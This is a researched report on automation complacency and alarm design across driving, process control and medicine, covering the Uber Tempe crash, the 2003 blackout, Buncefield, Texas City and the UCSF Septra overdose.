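Lack of training and supervision can't explain every such crash. On the evening of March 18, 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was testing hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The woman behind the wheel was a trained employee whose job was to watch the road and the automation. Uber prohibited its operators from using phones while driving.

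According to the NTSB's 2019 report on the crash, the operator spent about a third of the trip's driving time looking down towards her phone, which police concluded was streaming a television show. She looked up about one second before the impact. The NTSB thought an attentive operator would probably have had time to react, and described her long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency.

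The car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and never correctly predicted her path. Uber had also programmed it to wait one second before responding to an emergency, so that false alarms would not cause sudden braking. That delay used up most of the remaining time. The car, a Volvo, had its own automatic emergency braking, but Uber had disabled it whenever the test system was driving so that the two would not interfere with each other. Uber was relying on the operator to deal with anything its software could not handle.

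Five months earlier, Uber had reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one. The second person had mainly recorded data, and Uber did not consider that role a safety measure. The NTSB disagreed because a colleague in the next seat can notice when the operator isn't watching. The remaining operator also took over some of the recording. Uber had a camera pointed at the operator but rarely checked the footage.

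The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor as the probable cause. It said Uber contributed through inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and a lack of measures against complacency. It also cited Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk and Arizona's weak oversight of testing as contributing factors.

Uber had given the operator a job that required continuous watching, removed the person most likely to notice a lapse, and made the operator the last defence. This supports the view that employers automate faster than they redesign the human role. But the operator's duty was clear, and she broke an explicit rule for much of the trip, which is closer to misuse than to a gradual loss of vigilance. After the crash, Uber put two people back in each car, began to monitor operators in real time, and kept Volvo's emergency braking on. Because Uber made these changes together,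 we can't tell from its experience which mattered most.

Only the operator faced criminal charges. In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber. A grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. In the Air France 447 case, by contrast, a Paris court convicted the companies in 2026 and did not blame the pilots.

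### How ordinary drivers behave

Crashes show what inattention can lead to, but not how common it is. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by insurers, has studied this with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (IIHS, 2024) summarises two studies in which volunteers drove instrumented cars for a month.

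In the first study, 29 people drove a Volvo whose Pilot Assist system required hands on the wheel. They ate, groomed themselves or used electronic devices more often with the system on than when driving without it. Researchers divided the volunteers into three groups because Volvo updated the software during the study. Two groups became more distracted in the second half of the month. The third did not, but from the start its members were distracted for more than 30% of the time they used the system.

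Pilot Assist may not have caused all the extra distraction, because drivers chose when to turn it on, and some may have done so because they wanted to eat a sandwich. The rise over the month in two of the groups is better evidence of growing complacency, although quiet roads or changing habits could also have contributed.

In the second study, 14 people with no experience of partial automation drove a Tesla Model 3. They covered a little over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 attention warnings, about one every three miles, though in about half the cases the driver had at least one hand on the wheel and was apparently not turning it enough for the sensor to register.

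From the first week to the fourth, the rate of initial warnings rose by 26%, while the rate of escalated warnings fell by 64%. Drivers typically responded within about three seconds, usually by nudging the wheel. Over time, they spent more of the period around each warning looking away, doing something else or with both hands off the wheel, and they took their hands off again sooner after the warning stopped.

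The drivers had learned to satisfy the sensor without necessarily learning to watch the road. Only 72 warnings escalated, and 16 of those continued until the car locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip. One person accounted for 12 of these lockouts. A regulator who looked only at escalations would have concluded that the drivers were becoming more attentive.

Some drivers also misunderstand what their cars can do. In an IIHS survey cited by the NTSB, the share of owners who were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving ranged from 12% to 52% across three makes. Other research the NTSB cites found that drivers can see a hazard ahead and still fail to act because they expect the car to respond. An eye-tracking camera would not detect that mistake.

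### Weak safeguards, uncertain benefits

IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024) reports tests of 14 systems from nine manufacturers. IIHS rated none good, one acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor. To do well, a system had to detect when the driver wasn't facing the road or didn't have hands ready to steer, escalate its alerts quickly, and slow the car if the driver never responded. It also had to work only with seat belts fastened and emergency braking on.

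At least one system did well in each category, so manufacturers already had the technology for most of the improvements. When a test driver looked away with both hands full, the best performer, in a Lexus, sounded an alert after four seconds and began to slow the car after 16. Seven systems gave no combined visual and audible alert in the first 15 seconds.

Nine days after the Philadelphia crash, IIHS published poor overall ratings for Ford's systems in the Mach-E, although the systems were among the better ones at monitoring the driver. They responded at once when testers covered the camera or the driver's face, but they failed to detect that the driver was holding a phone-sized foam block.

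The ratings measure design features and do not show how many crashes each would prevent. It is also unclear whether partial automation prevents crashes at all. The IIHS (2024) reported two sets of findings on older BMW and Nissan models, one from insurance claims and one from police records in 17 states. Forward collision warnings and automatic emergency braking clearly reduced crashes, but researchers could not confidently attribute any further reduction to partial automation.

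The Nissan figures do not clearly show that partial automation prevented crashes. Nissan Rogues with collision warning and emergency braking had 49% fewer front-to-rear crashes per car than cars with no crash avoidance features, and those that also had partial automation had 62% fewer. But the apparent benefit of partial automation was just as large on slower roads, where drivers would have had little reason to use it. The difference was also greatest in the dark, and the cars with partial automation were more likely to have good headlights.

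Neither dataset showed whether the automation was on when the car crashed. Drivers use it for only some of their miles, so a modest benefit, or a modest harm from complacency, could be hard to detect. The cars dated from 2013 to 2019, and newer systems may perform differently. These studies give reason to doubt that partial automation makes driving safer, but they don't show that it adds danger.

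Tesla's own figures are much more favourable. Its Vehicle Safety Report for the third quarter of 2025 gives one crash per 6.36 million miles with Autopilot in use, and one per 993,000 miles for Tesla drivers not using it. These miles aren't comparable, because people use Autopilot mainly on highways, where there are fewer crashes per mile than on city streets, and they tend to drive manually in difficult conditions. Tesla publishes no comparison of the same drivers on the same roads, so we can't tell how much of the sixfold difference is due to Autopilot and how much to where people use it.

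### Who is responsible when the driver looks away?

US law generally holds the driver responsible under partial automation, but a Florida jury has assigned part of the blame to the manufacturer. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who was standing there with her.

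McGee testified that he had trusted the technology too much. Tesla argued that he alone was at fault and that he had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control. In August 2025 the jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* found Tesla 33% responsible and ordered it to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages.

In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, saying that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending and summarises a brief filed in July, in which the Chamber and other business groups support Tesla and argue that the verdict would oblige manufacturers to adopt safety features that are not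 standard in the industry. Without a federal standard for driver monitoring, juries are left to decide case by case what a car should have had.

Tesla has settled other cases before trial, including one it settled confidentially in September 2026 over a 2023 crash in California. A Model S on Autopilot had hit a fire truck at about 70 mph, killing the driver and seriously injuring his brother. According to IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026), the judge had allowed the family to pursue a claim that Tesla misrepresented what Autopilot could do. Because of the settlement, no jury will decide whether Autopilot's name and advertising encouraged the driver to rely on it.

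A verdict can show that a jury thought a company should have done more to keep a driver attentive. But the 33% in the Benavides case is a share of legal responsibility, not an estimate of how many such crashes better monitoring would have prevented. McGee had stopped watching the road for an ordinary reason, a dropped phone, and the jury still held him mostly responsible.

### A Tesla crash near Houston

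In June 2026 a Tesla Model 3 with Autopilot crashed into a family's house near Houston, Texas, killing a 76-year-old woman. The NTSB found that the driver had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. The crash therefore does not seem to have happened because the driver trusted the automation and stopped watching.

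A driver might floor the accelerator on purpose, during a medical emergency, or after mistaking it for the brake. Confusion about what the automation was doing could also contribute, but a driver who was complacent in the usual sense would more likely do nothing. Without the pedal data, investigators might have counted this as another case of a driver failing to supervise the car.

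## Process control: operators who rely on alarms

A control room operator may be responsible for hundreds of valves, pumps and tanks, too many to watch at once. Operators therefore spend much of a shift waiting for alarms, as their employers expect. Because relying on alarms is part of the job, it is harder to say what counts as complacency in process control than in driving, where the driver has one road to watch.

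### From instruments to screens

In older control rooms, each measurement had its own dial or paper chart in a fixed place on a wall panel. Operators could glance along the panel to see how the plant was doing, and colleagues outside read gauges on the equipment. Computer control replaced most of the panel with a few screens. Pipelines and power grids use supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) systems, in which devices at remote sites send readings to a central computer and carry out its commands.

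One operator can monitor far more equipment from a screen, but the screen shows only part of it, and the operator has to choose which part. Alarms help with that choice. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout* describes status alarms, which signal that a device such as a switch has changed state, and limit alarms, which signal that a measurement has passed a preset value. The investigators thought no one could follow everything on a power grid at once without such help.

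Relying on alarms is risky because an alarm may be silent when something is wrong but it can't sound. In 2003 and 2005, operators at three sites took silence to mean that nothing was wrong, when there was a problem and the alarm couldn't sound.

### The 2003 blackout

On August 14, 2003, a power failure that began on the network of FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, spread across eight US states and into Canada. It left 50 million people without electricity (Shepard, 2003, *DOE Report Says Blackout Was FirstEnergy's Fault*). FirstEnergy's alarm software had stopped working that afternoon. It stalled while processing one alarm, and new data piled up behind it.

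| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:14 | FirstEnergy's control room receives its last valid alarm |
| 2:32 | AEP, a neighbouring utility, phones about a shared line that disconnected briefly at 2:27 |
| 2:41 | The computer running the alarm software fails, and a backup takes over the stalled program |
| 2:54 | The backup fails too |
| 3:05 | A major line touches a tree and disconnects |
| 3:08 | Technicians restart the main computer, but the alarms stay frozen |
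| 3:19 | AEP phones again about the 2:27 event |
| 3:32 | A second major line disconnects after touching a tree |
| 3:41 | The line that AEP phoned about disconnects for good |
| 3:42 | An operator tells the technicians that nothing seems to be updating |
| 4:06 | Another major line fails and the blackout begins to spread |

The rest of the control system kept collecting correct readings. The operators could have found the failed lines by checking their screens one at a time, but they didn't know they needed to. FirstEnergy had no alarm to signal that the alarm system had failed. When the computers broke down, they automatically paged the technicians, who did not tell the operators.

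The operators had other clues. Screens that normally refreshed every one to three seconds took as long as 59 seconds. Pens on the paper charts drew flat lines, and there is no sign that anyone noticed. When AEP phoned the second time, a FirstEnergy operator replied that the control room had received no alarms and so saw no problem. At about 3:35, power plants began to phone about voltage spikes, and an operator suggested that the trouble was "somebody else's problem".

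Nobody could reasonably expect these operators to scan every screen all afternoon, so their response to the phone calls is better evidence of complacency than their failure to notice the first line. They could have checked the line's actual status when the calls came in, but they treated the absence of alarms as a reason to doubt people who had seen something. They checked only after AEP reported that the line had disconnected for good.

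Earlier action might have prevented the blackout. The Task Force calculated that the grid was still within its operating limits just before the first line failed at 3:05. By about 3:46, the only possible remedy was to cut off at least 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron, and even that may have been too late. With working alarms, the operators would have had about 40 minutes to act.

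But the alarm failure was one of several causes. All three lines were carrying less than their emergency limits and failed because FirstEnergy had let trees grow too tall beneath them. The company had not adequately studied how several failures at once would affect its network. The regional coordinator, MISO, should have provided a second check, but its monitoring program was effectively out of service for almost four hours. An analyst had switched off the program's automatic timer to fix a problem and forgot to switch it back on before going to lunch.

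*August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), by NERC, the industry body that then set voluntary rules for the grid, attributes the blackout to the decisions of people and organisations and rejects "the alarm processor failed" as an explanation. FirstEnergy's decisions support this view. The alarm software had failed before, yet the company had not prepared its operators adequately for emergencies. It also had not given them a wall map of the network, which many other control rooms had and which might have shown the failed lines.

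### Buncefield

At 6:50 p.m. on December 10, 2005, petrol began to flow from a pipeline into Tank 912 at the Buncefield fuel depot, north of London. At 3:05 the next morning, the tank's level gauge stuck, so the display showed a constant level while the tank kept filling.

The tank had three high-level alarms, but all of them used the reading from the stuck gauge, so none could sound. A separate switch should have detected the high level, sounded its own alarm and shut off the flow, but it didn't work either. It needed a padlock to hold its test lever in the working position. The contractor who installed the switch left the padlock off, apparently thinking it was only there to prevent tampering.

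Petrol began to spill from the roof at 5:37 a.m. It formed a cloud of vapour about 360 metres across, which drivers and passers-by noticed before the control room staff did. Someone pressed the fire alarm at 6:01, and the cloud exploded almost immediately, probably because starting the firewater pump caused a spark. The explosion injured more than 40 people, and the fire burned for five days. Nobody died, partly because it was early on a Sunday and the neighbouring industrial estate was nearly empty.

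The supervisors had two and a half hours to notice that the displayed level had stopped rising. At 550 cubic metres an hour, the pipeline's flow rate for most of that time, the tank would have taken in nearly a quarter of its capacity. *Buncefield*, the official account by Britain's safety and environmental regulators, the Competent Authority, attributes their failure to notice to the "practice of working to alarms". Supervisors let tanks fill until an alarm prompted them to act, and each of the eight used the alarm levels in their own way.

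This looks like complacency, which is usually explained by a machine that hardly ever fails, but the gauge had stuck 14 times in the previous three and a half months. Supervisors often freed it by raising it to the top and letting it settle again, and they did not always record the fault. The operations manager didn't know how often it stuck. At least some supervisors distrusted the system. One had asked for a backup switch, and they had brought a small alarm clock into the control room, which they sometimes used to remind themselves that a tank was nearly full.

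The job made it difficult to monitor the tanks in any other way. One screen served the whole gauging system and could fully display only one tank at a time. On the night of the explosion, the window for Tank 912 was behind four others, at or near the back. People elsewhere controlled the pipeline filling the tank, and the supervisors had no display of its flow. Shortly before the explosion, the flow rose from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour without their knowledge.

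The amount of fuel passing through the depot had quadrupled since the late 1960s, with much of the increase coming after a neighbouring terminal closed in 2002. Supervisors worked 12-hour shifts with no fixed breaks, and overtime sometimes brought their week to 84 hours. But they had resisted the hiring of another colleague because they would have lost overtime pay. They had about 15 minutes, unpaid, to hand over to the next shift, using a form designed for only one of the three pipelines. On the night of the explosion, they seem to have been confused about which pipeline was filling which tank.

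The Competent Authority notes that later versions of the gauging system could sound an alarm when the level did not change as expected. A paper hosted by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre reports that the depot already had such a function. Operators could enter a planned delivery, and the system would compare it with the actual change in level. But nobody had set it up correctly for Tank 912 that weekend, and the operators had not been using it properly. If this is right, the depot had a function that could have revealed the stuck gauge but had not made it part of the supervisors' routine.

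*Buncefield response*, by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, reports that five companies were convicted and had to pay almost £10 million in fines and costs. The judge spoke of "a more-or-less complacent approach to matters of safety". He was describing the companies, which had tolerated a faulty gauge and a switch that did not work, rather than a supervisor who checked a screen too rarely.

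### Texas City

Nine months before Buncefield, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, overfilled a tower in much the same way. On March 23, 2005, they were restarting part of a unit that makes ingredients for petrol, including a 170-foot tower that separates lighter hydrocarbons from heavier ones. For about three hours they pumped liquid into the tower and let almost none out.

The tower's level gauge covered only a five-foot range near the bottom. It was also wrongly calibrated, and once liquid had covered it completely, its reading fell as the liquid warmed and became less dense. The table compares the gauge's readings with the levels later calculated for the *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007), published by the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), which investigates chemical accidents.

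| Time | Level on the display (feet) | Actual level (feet) |
|---|---|---|
| 11:16 a.m. | 8.7 | 67 |
| 11:50 a.m. | 8.4 | 98 |
| 12:42 p.m. | 8.0 | 140 |
| 1:04 p.m. | 7.9 | 158 |

The operator at the control board expected the level to drop as the tower heated up, so the falling readings looked normal. A separate alarm, set at about 7.9 feet, should have sounded during the night but didn't, and he took this as confirmation. The gauge's own high-level alarm had been on since 3:09 a.m. That was also normal, because operators had filled the tower beyond the gauge's range in 15 of the last 19 startups. They knew that too little liquid could damage a furnace but did not recognise the danger of too much.

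At 12:41 p.m. the pressure in the tower rose. The crew blamed overheating, vented some gas and turned down the furnace. The board operator then began to open the outlet valve. Hot liquid flowed out through a heat exchanger, which warmed the liquid coming in. The contents of the tower expanded, and at about 1:14 the tower overflowed. Relief valves sent the liquid to an old vent stack, where it shot out of the top. The vapour exploded at 1:20, killing 15 people in and around nearby trailers and injuring 180.

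The board operator was watching the level, but the reading was wrong. He could still have worked out the danger, because he knew the outlet valve was shut. Liquid was entering at about 20,000 barrels a day, or roughly 2,500 barrels in three hours. But the control system showed inflow and outflow on different screens, and the outflow meter wrongly showed about 4,100 barrels a day leaving. Neither the display nor the startup procedure called for a running total.

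He also had little time to work it out. BP had merged two control board jobs into one in 1999 and later added a third unit to that job. By the company's estimate, running all three units on a normal day took 10.5 hours of a 12-hour shift. Internal reviews had recommended a second board operator for startups, but he was alone at the board. The one supervisor on shift who knew the unit well left at 10:47 a.m. because of a family emergency.

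The operator was working his 29th 12-hour shift in a row and sleeping five to six hours a night. The CSB estimated that he had lost 43.5 hours of sleep over that period and concluded that fatigue had probably contributed to the accident. The night shift had left him one line in the logbook about the liquid already in the unit. BP had cut its central training staff at the refinery from 28 to eight, and operators had no simulator on which to practise startups.

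Of the three accidents, this one most clearly supports the idea that employers automate and consolidate work without redesigning the job. BP had staffed the control board for an ordinary day, as in the example of the grower with six greenhouses. But bad maintenance also explains a great deal. Operators had reported the faulty gauge before the startup, and supervisors postponed the repair. A supervisor also stopped technicians from finishing their alarm checks because the unit was already starting up. If the second alarm had worked, even a tired operator might have questioned the level.

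BP emphasised afterwards that following the written procedure would have prevented the explosion. It told operators to keep the gauge at 50% and let liquid flow out automatically. The CSB replied that managers had not kept the procedure up to date and had accepted departures from it for years. Only one of the 19 startups had kept both the level and the pressure within their limits, and BP had not investigated any of the earlier 18.

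### Too many alarms

At all three sites, other evidence contradicted the silent alarm or the false reading. FirstEnergy's computers still held the correct state of each line, Buncefield's pipeline was still delivering petrol, and the outlet valve at Texas City was shut. A computer can compare such readings and sound an alarm when they disagree. Engineers who study such accidents will probably want to add several alarms, but two other refinery accidents show the danger of doing so.

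On July 24, 1994, an explosion hit Texaco's refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. According to HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a valve was closed, but the control system showed it as open, and the operators tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down. The displays gave them no overview of the process. HSE's full 1997 investigation report recorded 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion.

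This was an alarm flood, meaning more alarms in a short period than an operator can read and act on. The HSE concluded that the number of alarms had made the operators' response less effective. It recommended that control systems show an overview of the process and, where appropriate, compare the material entering it with the material leaving. The operator at Texas City had no such display eight years after that report.

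A longer alarm flood preceded a fire at the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio, on September 20, 2022. Several units had been having problems since the previous evening, and liquid naphtha, a flammable petroleum product, eventually reached a drum meant for fuel gas. More than 23,000 pounds of it escaped and caught fire, killing two brothers who worked there, Ben and Max Morrissey. The CSB's *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Issues Final Report into Fatal 2022 Fire* reports more than 3,700 alarms in the 12 hours before the fire. AIHA (2024), an association of workplace health specialists, reports 281 in the worst ten minutes.

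The usual guideline is that a person can respond to no more than ten alarms in ten minutes.

| | Alarms per 10 minutes | Average time between alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Most that a person can respond to | 10 | 60 seconds |
| Toledo, average over 12 hours | 51 | 12 seconds |
| Milford Haven, last 11 minutes | 250 | 2.4 seconds |
| Toledo, worst 10 minutes | 281 | 2.1 seconds |

If each alarm takes a minute to read, understand and act on, an operator who works without a pause through Toledo's worst ten minutes will deal with ten alarms and leave 271 untouched. A complacent operator has time to check but doesn't. In an alarm flood, even a perfectly attentive operator doesn't have enough time, so telling operators to be more vigilant will not help. They have to guess which alarms matter, and afterwards an investigator can easily find one they missed.

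Fewer alarms alone might not have prevented the Toledo fire. CSB's *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024) lists the alarm flood as one of four safety issues, along with weak protection against overflow, poor management of abnormal situations and a failure to learn from earlier incidents. According to AIHA, the refinery had not given operators a procedure for dealing with liquid in the drum.

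### How more alarms can make things worse

An engineer can add an alarm to a computer system by typing in a limit, whereas each new alarm on an old wall panel needed its own wiring and lamp. Each alarm may be sensible on its own, but one fault can set off many of them. If a pump stops, the flow falls, the level rises in one tank and drops in another, and temperatures further down the line drift. Each change may have its own alarm, although the operator only needs to know that the pump has stopped.

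Suppose a company responds to an accident by installing 200 new alarms, each of which gives one false alarm a month. Operators will hear nearly seven false alarms a day. If one of the 200 warns of a real emergency once in ten years, the operators will have dealt with about 24,000 false alarms in that time. They will probably learn to silence the new alarms without much thought, and when the real one comes, their response will look like complacency.

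A new alarm can also encourage people to stop checking for themselves. Buncefield's supervisors already had three alarms and an automatic switch, and they used the alarms to control routine filling. A fourth alarm would have been useless if it relied on the same gauge, but one that compared the gauge's reading with the pipeline's flow would have caught the fault if someone maintained it and the supervisors knew how to respond.

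Sometimes an automatic shutdown is the better choice. It doesn't need the operator's attention, so it works just as well during a flood of alarms. But Buncefield had an automatic shutdown, and it failed because nobody at the depot understood what the padlock was for.

### Alarm standards

One lesson the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) drew from Milford Haven was that companies should limit the total number of alarms to what an operator can effectively monitor. The Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association, a British-based industry body, put figures on this principle in its 1999 guide, EEMUA 191, and the International Society of Automation did the same in its 2009 standard, ISA-18.2.

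Both treat an alarm as a signal that requires the operator to do something. If no action is necessary, the information belongs on a display or in a log. A company that follows ISA-18.2 reviews every alarm and records what could cause it, what will happen if the operator ignores it, what the operator should do and how much time there is. It removes alarms that require no action and ranks the rest by urgency. Engineers can also program the system to suppress alarms that follow from a fault the operator already knows about.

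The target is an average of about one alarm every ten minutes for each operator, and two is the most an operator can manage over a long period. More than ten in ten minutes counts as a flood, and ISA-18.2 recommends that a control room be in flood less than 1% of the time. Floods matter more than the average, because a control room could meet the target over a year and its operators could still be overwhelmed by alarms during the hour when they most need help.

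The alarm rate at Toledo averaged about 50 times the long-term target over the 12 hours before the fire, which happened 23 years after EEMUA 191 came out. Publishing a guideline evidently doesn't guarantee that a plant can meet it in an emergency. The CSB made recommendations to the refinery's new owner, the Ohio Refining Company, and to the International Society of Automation and the American Petroleum Institute.

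The Ohio Refining Company has since added EEMUA's guidance to its alarm policy, according to a CSB summary. The company measures alarm floods daily and monthly and lists control boards that exceed a set number of alarms in ten minutes. Staff review each entry and decide what to change. The CSB has closed the recommendation. This is a sensible use of the guidance because it makes someone responsible for each flood, but the summary does not give alarm rates from before and after the change.

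Even a large fall in the number of alarms would not prove that operators catch more faults. A company can reach its target by deleting alarms that operators ignored or alarms that they needed. To tell the difference, it would have to test whether operators find faults sooner with the new set, for example on a simulator. The nuclear simulator studies did something similar for computerised procedures. Accident records are less useful, because serious accidents are rare at any one plant and companies usually change several things after each one.

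### The pipeline control room rule

Alarm standards deal with the information that operators receive. In December 2009, the US Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration issued a rule that covers most of a pipeline controller's job. The rule, *Pipeline Safety* (2009), requires companies to define their controllers' responsibilities and to provide the information, training and procedures needed to fulfill them. Companies must also prevent fatigue, manage alarms, and consider the control room whenever they alter equipment.

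The current text of *Control room management* is in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of federal regulations. The rule does not apply to refineries, but several of its requirements would have mattered at Texas City or Buncefield. Shifts must leave controllers enough time off for eight hours of continuous sleep, and companies must set a maximum number of working hours. At least once a year, they must review each controller's workload to make sure there is time to analyse alarms and react to them. They must also set out how one controller hands over to the next.

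PHMSA gave companies until 2013 to carry out parts of the rule, but in 2011 it brought the deadlines forward. PHMSA's *Control Room Management* gives October 2011 as the deadline for defining responsibilities and August 2012 for managing alarms. State regulators help enforce the rule. In training slides, the Railroad Commission of Texas (2016), which regulates pipelines, told companies to measure whether controllers have enough time to react, and listed ISA-18.2 as a reference.

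Inspectors using the form in PHMSA's *Gas Control Room Management* (2024) check whether a company has specified what the outgoing controller must tell the incoming one, and record whether they saw an adequate handover. An inspector with that form would probably have objected to the single line in the Texas City logbook.

But inspectors check whether a company follows the rule, not whether its controllers detect leaks sooner. It would be hard to tell from accident figures whether they do, because the rule took effect everywhere at about the same time, while companies were also replacing pipes and improving leak detection. The best argument for the rule is that it addresses documented faults. Investigators found poor handovers before both 2005 accidents, and the CSB thought fatigue had probably contributed to the one at Texas City. The case for a reasonable limit on hours also doesn't depend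 on any theory of complacency.

### AI that runs the plant

Some plants now let AI adjust the equipment directly. In early 2022 the Japanese companies Yokogawa and JSR had an AI system control a distillation process at a chemical plant for 35 days. It had learned by trial and error on a simulator, and it set valves that operators had previously adjusted by hand. ENEOS Materials, which took over the plant, adopted the system permanently in 2023. Yokogawa reported steady product quality, lower steam consumption, and less work and stress for the operators.

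With less routine work, operators might have more time to look for faults or less reason to look for them. Yokogawa's results don't show which is true, because they describe how well the process ran while the AI was working. Public evidence on how well operators supervise such systems still seems scarce in 2026.

The accidents of 2005 suggest an experiment. Researchers could run an AI controller on a plant simulator, freeze one level reading, and time how long experienced operators take to notice. If the controller relied on the frozen reading, it might keep adjusting valves smoothly while a tank overfilled, and the plant would appear to be under control. Researchers could then repeat the test with a display that compares the flow into the tank with the flow out.

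## Medicine: clinicians who check a computer's advice

Unlike a control room operator, who follows one process for a whole shift, a doctor, pharmacist or radiologist who uses decision support makes separate judgements about different patients. The clinician sees the software's answer before or while forming a view. Clinicians often don't take over from the software at any particular moment, because they should have been making the decision all along. The usual failure is therefore automation bias, which can occur when the software gives no alert as well as when it gives advice.

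Clinicians also get little feedback on their mistakes. An aircraft that flies too slowly soon stalls, but when a radiologist misses a cancer on a mammogram (breast X-ray), another hospital may find it a year later. In a set of 429,345 US screening mammograms from 1998 to 2002, radiologists missed about 17% of the cancers diagnosed within a year, or roughly one per 1,000 mammograms. A radiologist who reads 2,000 a year would miss about two and might never hear of either, which is too little feedback to judge whether software is helping.

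### An overdose in San Francisco

In 2013 a hospital run by the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) gave a 16-year-old boy, Pablo Garcia, 38½ antibiotic tablets instead of one. Robert Wachter, who headed hospital medicine there, discussed the error in an interview with UCSF (2015) and reconstructed it in his book *The Digital Doctor*. The blog Isegoria reprints long passages from his account.

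Pablo had come in for a colonoscopy. He had a rare genetic disease and regularly took the antibiotic Septra to prevent infections. Because he weighed only 38.6 kg, hospital policy required his doctor to order the drug by weight. Jenny Lucca, a resident (a doctor in specialist training), ordered 5 mg per kilogram, which the computer converted to 193 mg.

Septra tablets contain 160 mg, 17% less than the dose ordered. A second policy barred the pharmacist, Benjamin Chan, from approving an order that differed from the tablet's dose by more than 5%, so he texted Lucca to reorder the drug at 160 mg.

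Lucca reopened the order, typed "160" and clicked "Accept". But for children under 40 kg, the hospital had set the dose box to default to milligrams per kilogram. So she had ordered 160 mg for each of Pablo's 38.6 kilograms, or about 6,200 mg.

When the software displayed an alert, Lucca had dozens of unfinished tasks and took it for another trivial warning, according to a passage from Wachter in EyeWorld (2017). Her colleagues had advised her to ignore the alerts, and the excerpt O'Reilly's *The Doctor* describes one that appeared even when a doctor ordered Tylenol every four hours for a feverish child. Wachter explains in a passage quoted by Slackfeed (2015) that the hospital had decided not to make the system block doses far above the published maximum.

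The order then went back to Chan, who had to approve every prescription for the children's wards. He had just asked for a correction, and the order appeared to contain it. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Why we still need human relationships in an era of digital medicine* (2015) reports that he too ignored the alerts and saw what he expected to see. The hospital's analysis found that his pharmacy was too busy and its staff were easily distracted, according to KevinMD's *The downsides of automating health care* (2015).

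A $7 million robot packed the tablets. Rough Type quotes Chan telling Wachter that the hospital had stopped having pharmacists check the robot's work "because the idea is you're paying so much money because it's so accurate". The robot did pack exactly what the order called for.

The nurse, Brooke Levitt, had worked at the hospital for ten months and was covering a ward that was not her own. She had previously given Septra only as a liquid or through a drip. The number of tablets bothered her, and she thought of asking the head nurse, who was busy. According to GBH's *When Technology and Patient Care Collide* (2016), she scanned the barcode on the first tablet, and the computer indicated that the dose was correct. She wondered whether Pablo was in a research programme, then gave him the tablets. About six hours later he was confused and numb all over. He then had a seizure and stopped breathing,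 but survived.

| Check | What it compared | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Dose alert to the resident | The order with a normal dose | She took it for a trivial alert |
| Pharmacist's approval | The order with a normal dose | He expected the correction he had asked for |
| Packing robot | The tablets with the order | They matched |
| Barcode scan | The tablets with the order | They matched |

The robot and the barcode reader could only confirm that the tablets matched the order, so they could not catch a wrong order. The hourly position plot on the Royal Majesty had a similar weakness, because the officers made it with coordinates from the faulty GPS receiver. Only two of the four medication checks could catch a wrong order. If each independently caught nine wrong orders in ten, one in 100 would get past both, compared with one in 10,000 if all four checks worked that well. More would get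 through if the pharmacist relaxed because a doctor had already signed.

Levitt's error is a clear case of automation bias, because she trusted the computer over her own evidence that the dose was wrong. Lucca and Chan made the opposite mistake by dismissing a correct alert. A general campaign to make staff more sceptical of computers might have helped Levitt, but it could have made Lucca and Chan even quicker to dismiss the alert.

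The case partly supports the idea that the hospital had automated tasks without redesigning the jobs around them. The hospital had removed a pharmacist's check and left a new nurse on an unfamiliar ward with nobody free to ask. In The Hospitalist's *Potential Dangers of Using Technology in Healthcare* (2016), Wachter blames the speed of the change. He says most fields go digital over 10 or 20 years and deal with problems as they appear, but US government funding, about $30 billion from 2009, pushed hospitals to move much faster.

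But a better screen could have prevented the overdose without changing anyone's job. If the dose box had required Lucca to choose a unit each time, she would probably have chosen milligrams. UCSF also chose the default unit and the dose limits itself, and it might have made the same choices even if it had worked more slowly.

### When the display and the paper disagree

Other medication errors follow Levitt's pattern. Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week* describes a case in which a staff member was interrupted while entering an order for Dilantin, an epilepsy drug, and entered diltiazem, a heart drug, instead. A nurse had copied the doctor's handwritten order correctly into the patient's medication record. Another nurse, collecting the evening's drugs, noticed that the record did not match the dispensing cabinet's screen but believed the screen, and the patient's blood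 pressure and heart rate fell dangerously.

The nurse needed a rule for settling the discrepancy, such as going back to the doctor's original order. Closer monitoring would not have helped, because the nurse had already found the discrepancy.

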